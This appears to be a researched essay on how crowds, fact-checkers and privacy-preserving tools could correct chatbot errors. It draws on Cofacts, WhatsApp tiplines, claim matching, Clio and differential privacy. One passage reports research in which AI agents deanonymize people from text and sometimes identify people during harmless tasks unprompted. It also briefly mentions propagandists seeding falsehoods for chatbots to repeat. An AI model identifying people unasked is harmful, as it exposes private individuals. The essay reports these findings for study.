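An AI model learns from text that its developers collected before a certain date, so a later correction can't affect what it learned until they retrain it or release a successor. Copies of the error may also survive outside Wikipedia. A Wikipedia hoax about an Aboriginal god called "Jar'Edo Wens" got into at least one nonfiction book before editors exposed it in 2015, and it remained in the book after the article was deleted.

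Search could be much faster, because the chatbot can read the current version of a page. But the software has to run a search, find the corrected page and rank it above other pages, and the model has to base its answer on it. Any of these steps can fail. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that several chatbots still named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the correct date of Francis's death but still described him as the current pope.

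In other cases the chatbot uses the wrong page. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* covers an audit of 12,600 answers from six chatbots. One question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which a BBC Hindi article put at 7%. The model retrieved an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. A volunteer's correction to the Hindi page would not have changed the answer, because the model never used that page.

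Chatbots also differ in which sites they use. In the same audit, 28.5% of Grok 4's answers linked to the BBC, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5's and none of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's, probably because of differences in licensing and in which sites let AI companies copy their pages. English Wikipedia was the most-cited source overall, so it is about the best single place for a volunteer to put a correction.

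A model can become much more accurate when the right text does reach it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that used claims already checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Models did poorly even with web search. When the researchers supplied PolitiFact's own summaries, the best F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The summaries more or less contained the answers, so the study barely tested the models' judgment. But it suggests that a model will usually accept a good correction once it has one, and that finding the correction is harder.

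This route could have helped the voter in Phoenix. If the current rule was hard to find online, as de la Fuente and colleagues suspect, a volunteer could have put it on a prominent public page, with a link to the statute. Alyukov (2025) distinguishes such gaps in the available information, known as data voids, from deliberate attempts to plant falsehoods for chatbots to repeat. Propagandists also try to exploit this route, but filling a gap with a true statement is an honest use of it.

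Wikipedia can't include every correction, though. Its sourcing rules exclude facts that no reliable publication has reported, and its notability rules exclude most people and small businesses. Improving an article also doesn't help with errors that never came from a page, such as the three imaginary dissertations, unless the chatbot searches before it answers.

### Do chatbots change their answers after a fact-check?

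Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested whether its fact-checks changed AI answers. From February, its staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models a neutral question about a false claim just before publishing each fact-check, then asked again afterwards. In August, the charity reported that multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after publication.

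After fact-checks of fake images of the Earth appeared, Grok and one Gemini model used them to answer questions about the images correctly, while two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly. The models may have differed in whether they searched or in how they used the results. Lack of access to the fact-checks is a less likely explanation, because Google makes all the Gemini models and also runs the world's largest search engine.

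NPR's test the same month was more encouraging, with about three quarters of answers debunking the false story. Its 30 questions concerned Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. NPR drew these stories from NewsGuard, which had already documented them, so the chatbots had a better chance of finding a correction than on the day a fact-check came out. Much of this propaganda was probably too recent to be in the models' training data, in which case many of the right answers must have come from search.

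Neither test shows how long after a correction chatbots' answers typically improve. Asking a chatbot once before the correction and once after isn't enough, because its answers can change for no visible reason. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* addresses this by repeating 22 questions every day for ten weeks. On the sensitive civic questions, no model repeated the central piece of misinformation, but models sometimes presented outdated facts as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four.

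The same method would work for Wikipedia. Researchers could pick errors that editors are about to correct, so they wouldn't have to plant false information. They could ask several chatbots about these errors every day and record when the answers change. They would also need to ask about similar errors that nobody had corrected yet, since a model update in the same week could otherwise look like the effect of the edit. I expect the delay to vary widely, from hours for a chatbot that searches and cites the article to many months for one that answers from its training.

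### Grokipedia, a public page with an AI editor

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia launched in October 2025, publishes articles that the chatbot Grok writes or adapts from Wikipedia. Everyone sees the same text at the same address, so outsiders can check it in a way they can't check Grok's private answers.

Caulfield, who writes about how to verify online claims, discusses a check in which PolitiFact compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on the Nobel Prize in Physics and found them largely the same. Grokipedia had added a sentence, without a citation, saying that physics is traditionally the first prize presented at the ceremony. PolitiFact judged this wrong, but Caulfield argues that the sentence was right. The mistake is understandable because medicine is the first prize announced each October, while physics is the first presented at the December ceremony. If Grok had written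 the sentence in a private chat, neither PolitiFact nor Caulfield would have seen it, and a mistaken correction would also have gone unchallenged.

Readers of Grokipedia can suggest corrections but can't make them, because Grok decides which ones to accept. There have also been reports that its entries stopped updating. During such a halt, readers would have no way to fix even an obvious mistake, however many reported it. When ClueBot NG broke down, Wikipedia's human editors could still revert vandalism, only more slowly.

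## How have crowds checked messages that outsiders cannot see?

Grokipedia's errors are public, but fact-checkers cannot see the rumours that friends and relatives send each other on messaging apps such as WhatsApp and LINE. Since 2016, volunteers and journalists have worked around this by asking people to forward them the messages they doubt. This is the closest tested precedent for correcting AI chats by crowd. The main difference is that a forwarded rumour is usually an exact copy, while a chatbot words each answer afresh.

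### Cofacts and its stored replies

In 2016, volunteers from g0v, a Taiwanese community that builds public-interest software, started Cofacts to deal with rumours on LINE, Taiwan's dominant messaging app. A user who doubts a message forwards it to the Cofacts chatbot, which looks for it in a public database. If a volunteer has already answered that message, the user gets the stored reply at once. If not, the user can submit the message to the Cofacts website, where any registered volunteer can reply.

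Chen (2026), in *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management*, describes how loosely Cofacts controls its volunteers. They can stay anonymous, nobody checks their qualifications, and they don't have to cite sources. Cofacts can show several replies to one message, ranked by users' votes, so it doesn't need the agreement between opposing camps that X requires. Anyone can reuse the database, and a Thai nonprofit, Opendream, runs its own version.

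The design makes up for the lack of a second reader. One recipient takes the message out of the private chat, strangers check it in public, and the reply goes back through the same private channel to everyone who asks.

### Cofacts compared with professionals

In *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, Zhao and Naaman (2023) compared Cofacts with two professional Taiwanese fact-checking sites, MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center. By July 2021, Cofacts had received more than 60,000 requests. The researchers used software to find requests that matched a professional article on the same claim.

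In 879 cases, the professionals had not yet covered the claim when a user first asked about it. Cofacts replied on an earlier day than the professionals in 618 of these cases, on a later day in 65, and on the same day in 196. Where a professional article already existed, the median Cofacts reply took 17 minutes, and about half of the replies just linked to the article. The median reply took about 12 hours longer where the professionals never covered the claim, so some of the crowd's speed came from passing on the professionals' work.

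Cofacts and the professionals agreed on 317 of the 321 fresh claims (98.8%) where both gave a clear verdict. That figure overstates the crowd's skill, because the professionals had rated 309 of these claims false, so calling every message false would have produced 96.3% agreement. Still, Cofacts got all 12 true claims right, and at least two of the four disagreements were about labels or timing more than facts. Most chatbot statements are true, so a crowd checking them would need to be good at recognising true statements, and 12 cases are too few to show that Cofacts is.

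The professionals gave relatively more attention to Covid-19 and other medical topics, while Cofacts volunteers wrote more about scams and party politics. These differences were modest, and two statistical tests of the overall mix of topics found no significant difference. The two groups differed much more in volume. Only 2.4% of Cofacts replies matched a professional article. Although the software missed some pairs, the volunteers must have answered many questions that the professionals never addressed.

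One account wrote about 48% of all the replies on Cofacts, and eight others wrote another 33%. Of the requests that Zhao and Naaman used to test accuracy, about 61% had only one reply. Cofacts is therefore better evidence for what a few dedicated volunteers can do than for Condorcet's averaging. A similar system for chatbots might need only a handful of very active people, but it would struggle if they left.

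### WhatsApp tiplines in two Indian elections

A tipline is an account to which people forward private messages they want checked. On the Indian tiplines, the crowd noticed doubtful messages and professional fact-checkers checked them.

The Indian organisation PROTO ran a WhatsApp tipline during the country's 2019 general election and received 157,995 messages in four months. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) compares these messages with those from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about politics. The tipline had received 67% of the images shared at least 100 times in those groups, and 23% of the text messages shared that often. Published fact-checks covered only 10% of those popular texts.

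The tipline also received the most popular images early. Of the images that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups, about half reached the groups first. But of the 10% with the most shares, about 80% reached the tipline first.

Popular messages are more likely to reach a tipline because only one recipient has to forward them. If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of forwarding a message, a message that 5,000 people receive has a better than 99% chance of reaching the tipline, while one that 100 people receive has about a 10% chance. The same would hold for a chatbot's false claim, provided the system could match reports of the same claim across differently worded answers.

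These figures measure what the tipline received, only some of which PROTO had promised to check. The public groups are also an imperfect stand-in for private chats. However, three quarters of the distinct images sent to the tipline never appeared in those groups, which suggests that many came from private conversations.

Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, analysed 580 text messages that 451 users sent to tiplines run by six fact-checking organisations during those elections. Fact-checks were published an average of 2.92 days after the first request, and about 94% were published within four days. About two thirds of the messages never got a usable verdict, often because they were too vague or out of scope, such as a question about what the capital of India was.

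In 2019, half of the requests about a typical claim arrived within about five hours, and 90% within about five days. If the pattern was similar in 2021, most people asked before an answer existed. But a tipline has a record of who asked, so it can send them the fact-check once it is ready, which a public web page can't do for its past readers. Chatbot companies could do this too.

### Checking messages on the user's own phone

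A tipline helps only people who suspect that something is wrong. To warn everyone else, *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing a list of known falsehoods on users' phones and checking messages against it there. The company can't do this check itself because WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message.

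WhatsApp would compute a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of every image that fact-checkers had found to be false. The proposed type of hash changes only slightly when someone crops an image or adds a little text, so near-copies still match. The app would download the list of hashes and update it regularly. When a user sent an image, the phone would compute its hash and check it against the list before encrypting the message. The recipient's phone would repeat the check after decrypting it. If either phone found a match, the app could show a warning with a link to the fact-check, or block further forwarding.

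The researchers estimated the benefit by tracking 135 false images in Brazilian political groups around the 2018 election and 205 in Indian groups around the 2019 election. In Brazil, 40.7% of the shares came after a fact-checker had debunked the image. In India the figure was 82.2%, or 71.7% without one image that people shared more than a thousand times after it was debunked.

These percentages are upper limits on what the system would have stopped. It would have reached them only if every phone had received the new hash immediately and every user had heeded the warning or been unable to forward the image. The sample also leaves out false images that nobody had checked. In Kazemi's data from India, only 38.9% of shares of images that appeared both on the tipline and in public groups came after the first tip, so even an instant fact-check could not have prevented the rest. Reis's figure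 is probably higher because people keep sharing old pictures with false captions long after fact-checkers have checked them.

A chatbot app could similarly compare each answer, on the user's device, with a list of corrected claims. This would matter most where the company can't read the chats. But matching hashes wouldn't work, because two answers can make the same false claim in different words.

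### How claim matching works

WhatsApp rumours required much less claim matching than chatbot answers would. The 2019 tipline received 9,604 submissions containing the 257 claims that the researchers studied most closely, and 7,068 of the submissions (74%) exactly repeated another. The rest varied a good deal. One false message, which told voters missing from the electoral roll that they could demand a "challenge vote", arrived in 213 wordings and five languages.

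To match different wordings, software usually starts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The designer picks a threshold above which two texts count as a match. Kazemi and colleagues used 0.9, which had given an F1 score of 0.73 across several languages and about 0.85 for English and Hindi in an earlier test.

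A higher matching threshold reduces wrong matches but misses more true ones. In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) studied matching for a different purpose, to save computing costs by reusing a chatbot's old answers for new questions. They tested existing software on pairs of similar questions from the website Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the software's matches were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.97 cut this to 3%, but the software then found only about a fifth of the true matches.

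In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (November 2026), Arora, Aouidef and Goel asked whether notes from X could also correct posts on Bluesky, a smaller social network. They added a language model to make the final decision on each match. They took 340 claims from one week in May 2026 that had received a visible note, leaving out notes about a particular image or account. They found 916 matches in total, with at least one Bluesky post for 140 of the claims (41%). In 48% of the matches, the note was already visible on X when the Bluesky post appeared.

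Their software works in three stages. The first discards about 99% of posts because they are too short, share no distinctive words with any note or have a low embedding similarity. The second ranks the notes by similarity to each remaining post and keeps the top three. The third has GPT-5.6 Sol read the new post, each note and the X post that note was written for, and judge whether the note would help keep readers of the new post from being misled.

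The software found 70.1% of the posts that the researchers knew should match. The researchers had found those posts with similar search methods, so the software probably misses more in practice. Nearly all the missed posts were lost in the third stage, where the model rejected too many correct matches. In a separate test on 1.8 million posts from other days, 72.6% of the matches sampled were correct. More than a quarter of the matches would therefore have put a note under a post it didn't fit.

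People also find this hard. Two of the researchers judged the sampled matches separately and agreed on only 74% of them. Some disagreements came from misreading, but others were about whether a post made a factual claim or just expressed an opinion.

A smaller model that could run on a phone might do worse. On a balanced set of 300 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly attached 4 notes, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano wrongly attached 43. Matching notes on the phone would give users more privacy but would probably also show them more irrelevant corrections.

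### Right correction, wrong date or place

Most of the difficult cases involve two nearly identical statements. In one of Arora's examples, a post gives a country's temperature today as 55°C, and a note corrects it with measurements closer to 47°C. A new post forecasts 55°C for the same country tomorrow, which today's measurements can't refute.

This could easily happen in a chat about Arizona's ballot deadline. Suppose volunteers have approved a note saying that Arizona voters have five calendar days, not five business days, to fix a signature for the 2026 elections.

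| What the chatbot's answer states | Does the note apply? |
|---|---|
| Arizona voters have until Tuesday, November 10, 2026 | Yes, though the answer never mentions business days |
| Arizona gave voters five business days in 2022 | No, because the older rule still applied then |
| Another state gives voters five business days | No, the note is only about Arizona |
| Arizona voters have five calendar days in 2026 | No, the answer is already correct |

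The first answer may look less like the note than the other three do. To match it to the note, the software has to work out that November 10 is five business days after the election. Embedding models are poor at such distinctions. *SemanticALLI* (2026), a paper on reusing AI outputs, warns that an embedding model can represent two requests very similarly even when they differ in the one term that matters to a business.

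Attaching a note to the wrong answer could be dangerous in medicine. Someone might correctly write that 500 mg is too high a starting dose of labetalol. If the software attached that note to an answer about a patient whose doctor had raised the dose gradually, the patient might cut back on a drug they need.

Chat messages also leave out details that a post would normally include. If a user mentions Arizona in their first message, the chatbot may later say only "five business days" without repeating the state. In one of the failures Arora reports, a post complained about "that guy", and the model identified him from the note it was supposed to be judging. To avoid this in a chat, the software would need to read earlier messages, which may contain far more personal information than the claim itself.

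Notes also go out of date. Arora and colleagues suggest estimating how long each one will stay valid and rechecking its sources before reusing it. For the Arizona note, an expiry date at the end of 2026 would be enough.

### How often do chatbots repeat the same error?

Even good matching software is of little use if each false claim reaches only one person. A larger share of its flags are also wrong when true matches are rare. Suppose it flags 80% of the answers that contain a known error and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. About 89% of its flags are right if one answer in 100 contains a known error, but only about 7% are right if one in 10,000 does.

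Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often the same false claim recurs across ordinary users' chats. The closest evidence comes from programming. Chatbots that write code sometimes tell the user to install a software package that doesn't exist, an error that is easy to check against the official registries. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models from four companies nearly 40,000 programming questions each. Together, the models mentioned nonexistent packages 6,363 times, using 2,282 invented names.

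All five models produced the same 104 of these names. They make up less than 5% of the names but 2,699 of the false mentions, or 42%. The other names appeared 1.7 times each on average. So 104 notes could have corrected 42% of the false mentions, while correcting the rest would have taken over two thousand notes, most for names that appeared only once or twice.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of packages for the programming language Rust, also found that many invented names recur across models. Of the most frequent names, 38.9% clearly came from other programming languages or systems. Models make some of the same mistakes because they learned from similar text and apply the same patterns where they don't fit.

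This is encouraging for crowd correction, but package names are an unusually favourable case because software can match an invented name letter by letter, while a false claim about history or medicine can be worded in many ways. Churilov's questions also came from an existing research collection, and each model answered each question once, so the results don't show how many real users would have received the same name.

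People may also repeat questions less often outside programming. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives the share of questions for which a system could reuse a stored answer as 55% for code generation, 12% for general conversation and 6% for medical questions. These figures may be assumptions rather than measurements, and they concern repeated questions, not repeated errors. If they are roughly right, a correction to a medical answer would reach fewer later users than a correction to a programming answer.

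Errors can also recur outside programming when chatbots rely on the same bad source, as with the old Arizona deadline and the fake Wedgewood polls. The made-up dissertation titles in OpenAI's test are at the other extreme. I expect everyday errors to follow the pattern in Churilov's data, with a few very common ones and many that hardly anyone else sees.

A chatbot company could check a random sample of its answers, group the false claims by meaning and count how many users received each one. Publishing only the totals would show how much a few hundred corrections could achieve, while revealing little about individual conversations.

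### Community notes for everything

A matched correction still has to be shown to the reader. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes "community notes for everything", a layer of corrections across the whole internet. When a reader came across a misleading claim, the browser would highlight it and show a small card with context and sources.

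AI would write the notes. To avoid waiting for ratings, another AI system would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find each note helpful, given who was likely to be reading that page. Real readers' reactions would then be a check on the predictions.

The proposal assumes that such predictions can be accurate, which would be harder to check in private chats. Thousands of readers could react to the same card on a news site, but only one person could in a chat, so the system would have to learn from ratings of shared claims instead.

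Forethought also assumes that each text has many readers. It estimates that examining a tweet and drafting a note would cost 1 to 10 cents, which it considers cheap for a text with thousands of readers but possibly too expensive for a text with only one. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received one factual answer a week, examining every answer at that price would cost $12 million to $120 million a week.

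Reusing notes would be far cheaper. Arora's software costs about $151 per million posts, so running it on the same 1.2 billion answers would cost roughly $180,000 a week. The cost might be several times higher because chatbot answers are longer than Bluesky posts and often contain several claims. But the company would pay for research and ratings only once per claim, so the cost per reader would fall each time the claim came up again.

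Getting people to use the system may be harder than paying for it. Forethought concedes that most people won't seek out such a tool and suggests building it into products they already use. For chats, that would mean persuading the company whose model made the error to display the correction. An independent browser extension wouldn't need the company's cooperation, but it couldn't add notes to answers that people read in the chatbot's phone app.

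## What can users share from AI conversations without losing their privacy?

Tipline users forwarded rumours other people had written, so the messages revealed little about the senders. An AI chat contains the user's own words, often about health, money or family, and a reader may need those words to understand a mistake the AI made.

A woman might tell a chatbot that she is 29 weeks pregnant, has asthma and works as the only midwife on a small island, then ask about labetalol. If the chatbot replied that 100 mg is a safe starting dose, a checker who saw only that answer would approve it, because 100 mg is the usual dose. But labetalol can narrow the airways of people with asthma, so the answer would be dangerous for her. The checker needs to know about her asthma but not her job or her island, which would identify her, so somebody has to separate the details needed for the check from those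 that identify her.

### Shared chats that strangers found

In July 2026, Reddit users showed how to find other people's Claude conversations through Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports at least 200. The Swedish report *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer* (Staunstrup, 2026) puts the number in the thousands and mentions cryptographic keys and medical records.

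The users had created links to share these chats. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it had not given search engines a list of the links, which suggests that users had posted them somewhere public. Horne (2026) reports in *Ever shared a Claude chat?* that unshared chats were not affected and that the search results appear to be gone. Horne also recalls that in 2025 some users of Meta's AI app seemed not to realise they were posting their conversations to a public feed, despite a disclaimer saying so. Staunstrup adds that OpenAI and Grok have had similar exposures.

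These users chose to share something, but many probably expected a much smaller audience. A system that asks people to donate chats for fact-checking would therefore have to tell them exactly who will read each one. It should also warn them that deleting a chat later won't delete other people's copies.

### Why deleting names isn't enough

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, gender and date of birth are enough to single out about 87% of Americans. Other researchers took film ratings that Netflix had published without names and matched them to public profiles on the film site IMDb. These attacks used to require structured data or a lot of manual work, but language models can now do something similar with ordinary text.

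Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents web search and descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. The descriptions were based on what the users had written online and left out their names. The agents correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and about nine in ten of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers also tested the agents on interviews about AI use that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agents identified 9 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, as far as the researchers could verify by hand.

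The Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people, because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles before the researchers removed the links. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) went through all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection and confirmed a match for only 43 (3.4%). The true number may be higher, since the published interviews don't include the participants' identities to check matches against.

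To measure success more exactly, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best setups identified 47% to 48% of these people. The researchers then masked the names in a sample of the interviews whose subjects agents could identify. At least one agent still identified the subject in 85.3% of the sample. Replacing telling details with false ones halved the average success rate, but false details could also ruin a fact-check.

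The risk therefore depends heavily on how much information about a person is already online. If the island's clinic lists its staff on the web, the midwife would be easy to find. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes identify people during a harmless task, even when nobody has asked them to. An AI writer might do the same while researching a donated chat to draft a note.

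People without a public profile can also be recognised from their earlier chats. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) compared anonymous chats with older ones from known users, using the kind of embedding model used for claim matching. They correctly linked at least one chat for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same settings, the software wrongly matched up to 10% of users who had no earlier chats on file. Half of the WildChat conversations contained 45 words or fewer from the user. Using software to rewrite prompts and disguise the author's style made almost no difference.

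This attack requires a collection of the user's earlier chats, so the main risk comes from the chatbot company. It may be able to identify a user who reports an error to it "anonymously".

### Who sees what

| What the user shares | Who can read the user's words | What fact-checkers get |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chat, published | Anyone | The error and its full context |
| The whole chat, sent to the company | Authorised staff and contractors | The same, but only inside the company |
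| One extracted claim | Whoever or whatever extracts it | The claim, with little context |
| A place in an automated summary | A model, but no human analyst | The general subject, and roughly how common it is |
| A place in a count with random noise added | Whoever or whatever does the counting | An approximate number |

If only the AI company reviews a chat, it stays off the web, but strangers may still read it. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, covers reports that OpenAI pays outside workers to read chats. The same month, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about their privacy and that other companies reviewed millions of chats without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI says that it limits access to authorised people who need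 it, that it logs their access, and that users shouldn't enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review.

An extracted claim reveals much less than the conversation it came from. For the Arizona error, the claim could be "Arizona voters have until Tuesday, November 10, 2026 to fix a ballot signature", which contains nothing about the voter who asked. For the midwife, it could be "100 mg of labetalol is a safe starting dose for a pregnant woman with asthma", which a pharmacist could reject without knowing who the midwife is.

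A user could write out the claim themselves, but they would have to know which details matter. A model could write it instead, either at the company or on the user's own device. Fact-checkers have also proposed matching messages on the device. Either way, raters lose some context, such as how severe the user's asthma is or whether the chatbot had added a warning two messages earlier. They also can't tell whether a chatbot made the claim at all, so fake reports would be easy to write.

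For facts that anyone can look up, one extracted claim is probably the best option, because the raters need nothing else from the chat.

### How Clio summarises chats that nobody reads

Companies can also look for patterns without waiting for user reports. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, again without private details. Finally, a model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

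Clio shows analysts only the summaries that remain after it filters out private information. When Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

Anthropic has since renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside researchers. Anthropic (2026) describes three studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only summaries and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. The team did link one group of chats to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its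 minimum group sizes substantially. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of Clio, that layered protections like these can still leak private details because they carry no formal guarantee.

Such a system would detect false answers imperfectly. If the model that reads the chats relies on the old Arizona rule, it won't flag the old deadline as wrong. It may also flag errors that aren't there. Anthropic warns that when a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. These mistakes are hard to catch because no person reads the chats.

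The sample also misses rare errors. Suppose a false claim appears in 10,000 of the 1.2 billion weekly answers from the earlier illustration. A random sample of 250,000 would contain about two of them, far too few to form a group. To expect 50, the company would have to process six million answers, which would cost around $3,000 at Clio's 2024 price. A company could easily afford that, so finding the error depends less on cost than on whether its model can recognise it.

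### How a minimum group size hides an error

The same threshold can also hide errors that users report. In a hypothetical example, a false claim reaches 10,000 users, and 5% of them (500) notice that it is wrong. Of those, 2% (10) report it, and half of those (5) agree to share their reports outside the company. If the company releases only claims with at least 20 shared reports, it would not release this one.

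The next table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time. It also includes results for a threshold of 50, which Annamalai and colleagues give as an example of Clio's minimum.

| Change | Shared reports | Released at 20? | Released at 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | No | No |
| Everyone who reports agrees to share | 10 | No | No |
| 15% notice | 15 | No | No |
| 10% of those who notice report it | 25 | Yes | No |
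| The claim reaches 100,000 users | 50 | Yes | Just |
| 15% notice and 10% of those report it | 75 | Yes | Yes |

We can compare the assumption that 5% of people notice an error with an experiment by Warren and colleagues. Participants rated wrong answers 0.15 points lower than correct ones on a five-point scale. If everyone who noticed an error lowered their rating by one point, about 15% noticed. If they lowered it to the bottom of the scale, about 5% did. The assumed 5% is therefore at the low end of a plausible range, although the participants were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked.

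The example also assumes that software recognises all five reports as the same claim. In the test by Arora and colleagues, claim matching found 70.1% of the matching social media posts. Under the starting assumptions, an error has to reach about 40,000 users to collect 20 shared reports. If matching misses three in ten reports, the error has to reach about 57,000 users to meet a threshold of 20, or about 143,000 to meet a threshold of 50.

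The reporting and consent rates are harder to replace because there seem to be no good published figures for chatbot errors. Both rates matter a great deal, since raising the reporting rate from 2% to 10% helps as much as having five times as many people receive the error.

A threshold restricts only what leaves the company, so staff could look up the Arizona deadline after the first report. Not every claim needs the same protection, since a sentence about a state's ballot rules exposes nobody, even if only one person reported it. A company could release such claims at once, after checking that they contain nothing personal, and keep the threshold for claims that describe a user's circumstances. This would let it release many of the errors in the table, but not an error about a rare combination of illnesses, which may affect so few people that it identifies them.

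### Adding noise to the count

Even aggregate statistics can reveal something about one person. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the figure for high frustration, anyone can work out that it applies to the one remaining conversation. Similarly, suppose a woman tells her neighbour that she complained about an AI answer on a drug. If the public count of reports for one such answer rises from 41 to 42 that day, the neighbour can guess that it was the one she complained about.

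Differential privacy prevents this by adding randomness to what the company publishes. It requires that the published result be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. Let *D* be a set of reports, and let *D′* be the same set with one report added or removed. A program *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

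The number *ε* sets the strength of the protection. One report can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely at *ε* = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at *ε* = 1. A smaller *ε* gives better privacy but needs more noise.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) applies this to summaries like Clio's. The software adds a random whole number *η*, positive or negative, to the size of each group, with probabilities

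$$\Pr(\eta = z) = \frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}\, e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$$

The noise is most likely to be zero, and larger values in either direction are steadily less likely. The software then releases a group's summary only if the group's noisy size reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 50. Their runs divided 2,000 records into 10 groups, so the average group had 200 records, well above the threshold.

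In the reporting example, with a threshold of 20 and *ε* = 1, the noise usually changes a count by only one or two. It would push an error with five reports past the threshold about once in four million attempts, and an error with 25 reports would pass 99.8% of the time. At *ε* = 0.1, the typical change is about 14, so the error with five reports would pass 12% of the time and the one with 25 would pass only 71% of the time.

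The formula protects each report separately, so a person who sends ten reports gets weaker protection unless the company counts only one. It also covers only the numbers, so a summary's text needs separate protection. Tamkin and colleagues didn't use differential privacy for Clio because it is hard to apply to rich written descriptions.

Differential privacy ensures that one person's report can barely change what the company publishes, so an error that only one person reports can't reliably reach the outside crowd this way. The method is therefore well suited to measuring how common a known error is, but poorly suited to discovering a new one.

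### What donated chats can stand for

Outside researchers already have one large set of donated chats, WildChat, whose original version has a million conversations. The project offered free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, and users explicitly agreed that it could publish their conversations with identifying details removed. Because users knew that others might read what they wrote, sensitive chats may be less common in the set than in ordinary use.

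Even so, OpenAI found that WildChat predicts some problems fairly well. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final answer to each. Another model graded the answers for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The researchers then compared the results with rates from at least about 200,000 real conversations with each model.

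For three of the models, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average. If the prediction was that a behaviour occurred in 10 out of 10,000 answers, the real number would typically be between about 3 and 30. That is close enough to separate common problems from rare ones, though some predictions were off by a factor of ten.

Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that the researchers associate with AI agents as in the other categories. The six include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, so WildChat is least reliable for some of the failures that fact-checkers care about most.

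This method uses old questions to produce new answers, so a donated question can stay useful long after its original answer is out of date. A 2024 question about Arizona's ballot rules, asked again in 2026, would still have exposed the outdated deadline. But questions also contain most of the personal details. And old donations can't show how many people received a particular false claim last week, which a crowd would need to know to decide what to check first.

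Newer donations would help, but they might not represent everyone. Anthropic had its outside partners first test their research questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude chats because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

### What happens after a thumbs-down

Users usually report a bad answer by clicking a thumbs-down button, which can share more than the mistake. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Temporary chats and, by default, business accounts are exempt. But if a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training.

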